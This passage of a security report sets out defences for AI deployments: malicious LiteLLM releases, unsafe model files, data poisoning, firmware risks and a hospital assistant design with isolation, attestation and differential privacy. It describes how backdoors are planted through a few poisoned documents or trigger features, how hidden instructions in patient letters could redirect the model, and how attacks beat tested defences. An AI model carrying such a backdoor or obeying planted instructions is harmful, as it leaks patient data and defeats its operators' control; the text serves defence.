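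Approval normally required a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish faster, although the attacker could have used their first token to remove it anyway. On 21 October, the official system built, signed and published the malicious version. Its signature and origin therefore looked correct, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*.

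*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users downloaded this version about 49,000 times, although it was on PyPI for less than two hours. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud accounts could use. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach. In November, attackers also hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes malware that searched for secrets in Microsoft's cloud and in GitHub's automated build service.

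Two simple habits would have protected most users from both LiteLLM attacks. The first is to use a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The installer rejects any file whose hash differs from the one listed. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the March attack fetched the newest version.

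The second habit is to wait a few days before installing a new release. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions within three hours each time, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. But waiting delays security fixes, so urgent ones need an exception. It also depends on someone else finding the malware. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from users. If every user waited, researchers who scan new releases would have to find the problem, and they might miss malware that did nothing for a week.

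A stronger check is a reproducible build, in which someone independently builds the package from the public source code and compares the result with the published file. LiteLLM's public source code for the October version was clean, so this comparison would have exposed the malicious release.

### Model files

Pickle, Python's traditional format for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call other functions, including one that downloads and starts a program. Loading a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's code before anyone uses the model.

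Sharing sites scan for such files but miss some of them, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. Security agencies in eight countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and the US National Security Agency (NSA), published this guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026.

The agencies recommend file formats that hold only weights, such as safetensors. A safetensors file starts by listing the dimensions and position of each table of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loading software copies these numbers into memory and runs no instructions from the file. The agencies say such formats rarely have significant disadvantages, so a hospital can reasonably accept only models that use them.

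A safe format protects only the loading step. Many models come with separate code, for example to prepare the input, and that code can be malicious too. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights for another program to reassemble. Or they can plant a backdoor by changing the weights so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger.

A valid signature proves that someone with the publisher's key signed this exact file, but not that the signer was honest or that the file is harmless, as LiteLLM's October release showed. A hash gives even less assurance if it comes from the same site as the file, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash too.

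Both are more useful after a platform has approved a model. Hokkaido University Hospital could record the hashes of its weight files and regularly check the files against them, which would reveal any later change. A reproducible build of the weights would mean repeating the training, which very few organisations could afford.

### Poisoned data

An attacker who can't change a model directly may be able to plant a backdoor through its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant across models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

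Researchers found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. These documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, according to Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*. In the main tests, the backdoor only made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, so a subtler behaviour might need more documents. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

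Spot checks are nearly useless against so few poisoned documents. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the largest training set contained about 260 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document. A filter that caught 99% of them would help more, but an attacker could respond by planting 25,000 so that about 250 got through. Those 25,000 would still be only about one document in 10,000.

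Adding clean data can even make data poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the same model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The team then repeated the training with 100,000 extra lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This time, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

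Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name "Michael" and the task always appear together, so training can't separate their effects. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, so the name distinguishes the poisoned lists from the clean ones.

The German experiment is unusual because this kind of hidden transfer works only between models that started out identical. But the researchers saw the same effect in a small image classifier. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7, along with some correctly labelled digits. It then misclassified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. In a hospital, a mark that one scanner leaves on its images could conceivably act as a similar trigger.

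A hospital therefore can't confirm that a supplier's dataset is safe by inspecting it or training a test model on it alone. The examples may look harmless and become dangerous only when combined with the hospital's own clean records. Engineers have to test the model trained on all the data together, and retest whenever they add more.

Even these tests will miss a backdoor if they don't include its trigger. Testers can vary the features that distinguish one source from another, such as names, formats and scanner marks, but they can't try every possible trigger. If the hospital records which supplier each example came from, it can at least remove a suspect source and retrain. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues also require outside data to be held in an isolated staging area for automated checks and human review, though sophisticated attacks may still get through.

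### Firmware and hardware

Firmware is stored in chips on the server's circuit boards, so erasing the disks and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove it. It also starts before the operating system, so malicious firmware can put malware back after every reinstallation.

The NSA and its partners recommend signed firmware and verified boot, in which each program checks the next one's signature before starting it. Verified boot blocks unapproved firmware, while measured start-up, the first step of attestation, only reveals its presence. A platform benefits from using both, because NVIDIA's researchers disabled a start-up check from a server's management controller. Neither method detects a flaw in the maker's genuine firmware or an altered circuit inside a chip.

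Protection against altered hardware starts with the purchase. Under the draft SL5 standard, a company would keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical their parts are, buy only from qualified manufacturers and pass its requirements on to those manufacturers' subcontractors. It would also test whether parts are counterfeit and inspect them for tampering.

Inspection can reveal an extra component on a board or a broken seal. It is much less likely to find a change inside a chip, because examining the circuits usually destroys it. Using several suppliers where possible limits how much one compromised part can affect. Few hospitals can inspect at this level, but they can buy from authorised dealers and install fresh firmware from the maker before connecting a server.

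### From request to approved copy

Suppose a hospital wants to use a new downloadable model, the package that runs it and a public dataset for fine-tuning. An intake process based largely on the joint guidance could have seven steps:

1. An engineer requests an exact version of each item and states which data and keys it will be able to reach.
2. The security team checks the suppliers and asks for bills of materials.
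3. The team downloads the files to an isolated machine that holds no patient data or passwords.
4. It compares hashes and signatures with the publisher's and rejects any model file that can run code.
5. It scans everything for known malware and vulnerabilities.
6. It runs the software and the model in isolation, watches for unexpected network connections and tests the model's answers, before and after fine-tuning.
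7. A second person approves the files and copies them to an internal registry. The hospital's other machines can install only from there.

A software bill of materials lists every component in a program, with its version. The AI equivalent also covers details such as a model's training data sources and known limitations. These lists are most useful after someone finds a problem in a component. On 21 October, a hospital with complete lists could have found every machine running LiteLLM 1.107.0 within minutes. But the supplier usually writes the list, so it may be incomplete or wrong, and even an accurate list doesn't reveal tampering.

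The scans in step 5 catch only known threats. They compare files with records of earlier malware and published flaws, so they could easily have missed the malware in the new LiteLLM release on the morning it appeared. Searching bills of materials for vulnerable components has the same limit. The tests in step 6 can catch new threats, but only if the malware acts during the test or the testers happen to try a backdoor's trigger.

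Isolation, formats without code and the internal registry can help even when nobody recognises an attack. On the isolated machine, the LiteLLM malware would have found no valuable keys to steal. The registry would have kept the hospital's other machines from fetching the new version automatically. A hospital that can't afford all seven steps should start with these three.

If an approved package later turns out to be malicious, the hospital has to delete it, rebuild the affected machines and replace every key those machines could reach. It should also test that the old keys no longer work, because LiteLLM's October breach began with a key that staff had marked for revocation but never revoked.

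## How are all these controls combined in one design?

A platform needs most of these controls at once, and a control that works on its own can fail when combined with another. A protected chip may hide a prompt from the machine's operator while a shared cache reveals the same prompt to another customer. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models that companies offer as a service. Only seven cover more than one layer of the service, and none tests how defences at different layers work together. Platform designers therefore have to rely partly on judgement.

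### A group of hospitals and its attackers

Suppose a group of five European hospitals holds the records of 900,000 patients. It wants an AI assistant to answer its 3,000 clinicians' questions about patients' charts and draft discharge letters. The group downloads a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, fine-tunes it on old discharge letters and runs it on rented accelerators. Clinicians send about 15,000 prompts a day.

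Fine-tuning leaves the downloaded weights unchanged. The group trains an adapter, a small extra set of weights that the software combines with the model when it runs. The public model takes up 120 gigabytes and the adapter 400 megabytes. Only the adapter has to stay secret, but both need protection from tampering.

The most likely attackers are criminals who want to sell records or demand a ransom. Employees may look up a neighbour's records, or take a bribe to look up someone else's. Outsiders can get text into a patient's chart because hospitals constantly receive letters from other clinics. The group also has to consider malicious software packages and the staff of the company that owns the machines. It can't afford to keep out a foreign intelligence service, so it aims for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders.

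The GDPR already requires the group to protect the data. If the assistant counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the group will also have to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by August 2028.

### What stays out of the weights

Because nobody can reliably delete a record from trained weights, the group trains the adapter only to write good letters and has the assistant retrieve the facts about each patient. The group leaves psychiatric, genetic and HIV records out of the training data, along with all records of patients who have rare diseases or have objected.

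*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) lists controls for each phase of an AI system's life. For fine-tuning, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of that guide, puts first removing or replacing identifiers and using less data. The group selects 40,000 letters, at most one per patient. A model on the group's own servers rewrites each letter with fictional names, dates and rare details.

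The group then trains the adapter with differential privacy at ε = 2. Each patient contributes only one letter, so the guarantee for a letter covers that patient's whole contribution. The letters come from 4.4% of the patients, so someone who knows only that a neighbour is a patient would start out 4.4% sure that the adapter was trained on the neighbour's letter. Studying the adapter could raise that to at most 26%.

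Private fine-tuning may make the letters worse. Noor and colleagues found that small models lost a lot of accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues cite work in which private fine-tuning came close to ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks. That work used large batches and trained only a small part of the model, as the group does. Doctors should compare letters from the private and ordinary versions before the group decides. If they reject the private version, the group can drop the adapter and put a few invented sample letters in the prompt instead.

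Zhou and colleagues point out that two common precautions, deduplication and output filtering, would weaken the guarantee. If software drops a letter because it resembles another patient's, removing the other patient's letter can bring the dropped one back. The two training sets then differ in two records, but the guarantee is defined for sets that differ in one. The group instead cuts standard phrases from each letter without comparing it to other patients' letters. It also doesn't use an output filter to block text from the training letters, because a blocked answer would confirm that the text was among them.

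Training also produces checkpoints, and the group destroys all but the final adapter. The group could easily miss this step if it relied only on the RAND guide, which lists decommissioning under design and operation but not under development or deployment.

### Boundaries and isolation

Zhou and colleagues identify five boundaries between parties that have reason to distrust one another. The group handles each differently:

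- Between users and the service, a gateway in the hospitals' own data centre checks every login and request.
- Between customers on the same machine, the group avoids the problem by renting whole servers.
- Between instructions and data in a prompt, current models have no reliable barrier. The group assumes that the model will sometimes obey an instruction hidden in a letter.
- Between the group and the machines' operator, the accelerators run in confidential mode, and the gateway sends a chart only to a server that passes attestation.
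- Between the group and its suppliers, every package, model and dataset goes through an intake process with isolated tests and an internal registry.

The records, index, keys and logs stay in the hospitals' data centre. A rented server receives the model, the adapter and the passages needed for the current prompt. An intruder on that server could read charts that pass through it, but couldn't open the other patients' records.

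The group rents two servers with four accelerators each. They cost $280,000 a year, or $35,000 per accelerator, which is reasonable because clinicians use them around the clock. For training, the group rents a third server for a few days and gives it no internet connection. The group also plans for 15% spare capacity, since confidential mode can slow the reading of long charts by about that much.

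Renting machines gives the group more control than buying answers from a model company. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues evaluated, 30 work only if whoever runs the model installs them. The group runs its own model, so it can separate caches and train with differential privacy itself. But it can't turn on confidential mode or check attestation unless the machines' operator supports both. The contract has to guarantee that support before the group sends any data.

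### Permissions, keys and outbound traffic

A clinician logs in with a hardware key and opens a patient's chart. The gateway passes the clinician's permissions to the index, which searches only the passages in that chart that the clinician may read.

Searching one chart at a time also limits the damage from planted text. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that added five false texts for each targeted question to a collection of millions and produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. In the group's system, a false letter can affect only answers about the patient whose chart contains it.

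The adapter is encrypted, and the key module in the hospitals' data centre releases its key only to an attested server. Two people must approve each new version. RAND ranks role-based access first among its controls for model weights, ahead of encryption. The ranking comes from a weighted sum of the threats each control addresses, so it is useful for finding gaps but doesn't measure how well a control works.

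RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also recommends restricting which internal services a language model can reach. The group's assistant can't reach any of them directly, because a firewall outside the rented servers lets those servers connect only to the gateway. The clinician's screen shows plain text, without images or links. The assistant can't send email, so a doctor has to check each draft letter and send it through the record system.

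### Records for investigators

Guo and Tomlinson want operators to trace data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. The group keeps a list of which letters trained which version of the adapter. This list names everyone whose letter was used, which is the information attackers seek through membership inference. The group therefore encrypts it under a separate key and never copies it to a rented server.

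For each answer, the log records the adapter version, the fingerprint of the server's software and the passages retrieved from the index. If a private detail later appears in the wrong place, investigators can tell whether it came from a document or from the weights.

Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off. The sample plan in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) calls for an incident commander to be accountable for this decision, an engineer to carry it out, and lawyers to advise. To avoid delays at night, the group lets the on-call engineer disable the adapter immediately and tell the others afterwards.

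### The design in one table

| Asset | Attack | AI-specific control | Enterprise control | Test that shows it works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and index | The assistant quotes a chart to someone with no right to read it | Search limited to permitted passages of one chart | Hardware login keys; permissions from the record system | Test accounts ask about invented patients every night | Staff who misuse access they need for their work |
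| Charts in prompts | Hidden instructions in a letter send the chart out | Plain-text display; no tools that can send anything | Firewall that allows connections only to the gateway | Testers plant such letters and watch for outgoing traffic | A wrong answer that a doctor believes |
| Training letters | A user extracts a patient's details from the adapter | Rewriting; one letter per patient; differential privacy | Access for clinicians only | Markers planted in the training data | Details that the rewriting missed |
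| Adapter file | An intruder or employee steals it | Key released only to attested servers | Two-person approval; daily limit per account | Testers try to take out a dummy file | An intruder who controls a running server |
| Prompts on rented servers | The operator reads them | Confidential mode; separate caches | Dedicated servers; contract and inspections | The gateway has to refuse a server with altered software | Physical attacks on the hardware |
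| Software, public model and datasets | A supplier's file contains malware or a backdoor | Weights-only file formats; tests after fine-tuning | Internal registry; exact versions; waiting period | Engineers try to install an unapproved package | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tried |
| Logs | A thief reads them or an intruder erases them | Codes instead of names; text unreadable after 30 days | Unalterable copies; separate administrators | Investigators reconstruct a staged attack | Abuse that comes to light after 30 days |
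| The service | Costly prompts or ransomware stop it | Limits on tokens and time per answer | Backups; a second server | Staff rebuild the service on an empty machine | Some hours of manual work |

The last row has the least research behind it. None of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues evaluated is designed to protect availability or limit costs. Yet one attack they describe hid decoy puzzles in retrieved text and slowed reasoning models by a factor of up to 46. A fixed limit on the length of each answer is crude, but it stops one poisoned letter from occupying a server for long.

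### Four conflicts

Logging conflicts with data minimisation. Investigators want the full text of every conversation, while the GDPR requires the group to keep no more personal data than it needs. The group keeps the text for 30 days, encrypted under a key that changes daily, and two people must approve any access to it. For a year, it keeps the record of who asked about which patient. If an alarm goes off, investigators can copy the affected conversations to a separate store before their key expires. The group accepts that it won't have the text if it discovers abuse later.

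Shared caches save work but can reveal what colleagues have asked. The group gives each cache a salt that depends on the patient and on which parts of the chart the clinician may read, so only clinicians with the same access to the same chart can share a cache. There is still a minor leak, because one of them might notice from a fast reply that a colleague recently asked about the patient. The salt also means the server has to process the assistant's fixed instructions again for each patient. If these take 2,000 tokens and the chart 32,000, they make up about 6% of the first prompt.

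Zhou and colleagues describe a less strict alternative, SafeKV, which detects sensitive text and shares only the rest between users. It handled up to 2.66 times as much work as separate caches for each user and stopped over 94% of timing attacks on average. But nobody has tested its detector against an attacker who tries to fool it. A hospital would also gain little from it, since nearly all the text in its prompts is sensitive.

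Attestation slows patching because every fix changes the fingerprint that the gateway checks. New packages also have to wait three days. For urgent security fixes, the group replaces this wait with a few hours of isolated tests and approval by two people. The gateway then accepts both the old and new fingerprints while engineers restart the servers one at a time.

Afterwards, the engineers must remove the old fingerprint from the approved list. Otherwise an intruder could start the flawed version and still pass attestation. If a serious flaw has no fix yet, the gateway stops sending charts and the clinicians read them without the assistant.

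The last conflict is between outbound limits and throughput. If the gateway pads each answer to 8 kilobytes, a peak of five answers a second needs 0.32 megabits per second. A limit of 0.5 megabits per second would let these answers through, but it would also let a thief send out the whole 400-megabyte adapter in under two hours.

The group limits each account to 100 answers a day instead. This is 20 times the average use, so few clinicians will notice it. Since the rented servers can connect only to the gateway, a thief would have to smuggle the adapter out in answers to a user's account. At 800 kilobytes a day per account, this would take 500 days with one account, or ten days with 50 stolen accounts.

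### Testing the whole system

RAND recommends regular penetration tests and simulated breaches to find weak boundaries. In the group's tests, the testers start with a clinician's stolen password and later receive control of a rented server. They try to extract an invented patient's chart and a dummy file the size of the adapter. The group measures how much data gets out and how long staff take to react.

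The testers should know exactly how the defences work. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 12 defences against forbidden requests and prompt injection. The study's attacks got past all 12, and against most of them succeeded in over 90% of attempts. The original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Only five of the 20 defences of a model's behaviour in the review had been fully tested against attackers who adapt.

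Some tests have to cover more than one layer. The testers measure response times on the confidential servers to see whether one clinician can detect another's prompts. They also change one character of a server's software and check that the gateway does not send that server a chart.

The group uses marker records to test whether the adapter memorises its training data. It invents 900 patients and writes a letter for each that includes a random six-digit number. It adds 300 of the letters before the rewriting step, to test the whole process, and another 300 after it, to test the training alone. It keeps the last 300 out of the training data for comparison. After training, the testers give the model the start of each letter and see whether it completes the number.

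If prompting the model reveals none of the 300 numbers added after rewriting, the true leak rate for such details is probably below 1%. But a 1% leak rate across 40,000 letters would still affect 400 patients. The testers therefore also look for memorisation that prompting misses, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to numbers in its training data with those it assigns to numbers that were not.

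Invented patients are useful in the live record system too. No clinician has a reason to open an invented patient's chart, so any access sets off an alarm. If the index, the backups and the logs each contain different invented patients, finding one of their names on a criminal website shows which copy leaked.

To test permissions, a program logs in to 50 test accounts every night and asks about 20 invented patients from each. The group knows the correct result for each of the 1,000 combinations. The program also withdraws a permission and asks again a minute later to check whether the index is using outdated permissions.

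Twice a year, engineers rebuild the service from backups on an empty server. They must also restore the keys, since an encrypted adapter is useless without its key. They end the drill by rerunning the permission tests because an old backup may contain old permissions.

RAND recommends regular backups of weights, but each backup is another copy of whatever the adapter has memorised. Restoring a backup could bring back a version that the group withdrew because it leaked. The key module therefore keeps a list of withdrawn versions and destroys their keys, which makes every backup of them unreadable.

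### When a patient's record is in the model

Suppose a doctor notices that a draft letter contains another patient's phone number. Since unlearning is unreliable, the group plans to replace the adapter:

1. The engineer on call disables the adapter. The public model takes over within minutes and can still read charts, though its letters will be less polished.
2. Investigators check the log. If the phone number was in a passage that the index supplied, the permissions failed, and the adapter may be innocent.
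3. If the number came from the adapter, they look up the letter in the training list and find every version that learned from it. They also search the last 30 days of answers for the number.
4. The data protection officer assesses the harm. Unless a risk to patients is unlikely, the GDPR gives the group 72 hours from discovery to notify the authority. If the risk is high, the group also has to tell the patients.
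5. Engineers remove the letter, find out why the rewriting missed the number and train a new adapter from the public model.
6. The new adapter has to pass the marker tests before it goes into use. The group then destroys the keys to the old versions.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends similar steps: return to a safe version, retrain from a trusted starting point and test before going live. Retraining is affordable because the adapter is small. If it took two days on eight accelerators at $4 an hour each, it would cost about $1,500. This would be much harder for a company that had trained its whole model on private records.

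The coalition suggests using material from incidents in later training so that the model learns to resist similar attacks. In this case, that material contains the leaked phone number. The group would have to remove all patient data from it first, or the new adapter might memorise the number again.

If someone steals the adapter, retraining doesn't help. The group would have to assess the risk to all 40,000 patients on the training list and possibly notify them. Differential privacy and rewriting are most valuable in this case, because they still limit what the thief can learn.

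Guidance on such incidents is still developing. NIST plans to update its incident-response practices for attacks on AI.

### What changes for a frontier developer

A frontier developer that sells access to its own model could use much of the same design, because its software supply chain and its customers' records, prompts and logs need the same protection. The rows for the adapter and the training letters would change most.

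The adapter row becomes a row for the full weights. The data to protect grows from 400 megabytes to perhaps a terabyte, and the attackers now include states, so the developer needs measures from SL4 or SL5. A limit on outgoing data also becomes worthwhile, at least for a model that only the company's own staff use. Testers may need weeks to find out whether they can get a dummy file out unnoticed.

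The training-letter row has to cover copying through the interface as well as extraction. A strict daily limit per account wouldn't suit customers who run coding agents, so the developer has to look for linked accounts instead. The table also needs a new row for research insights, which RAND notes are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

The developer's response plan lacks the easiest step in the hospitals' plan, which is to return to a public model within minutes. The developer can only go back to an earlier model of its own, which may have memorised the same data.
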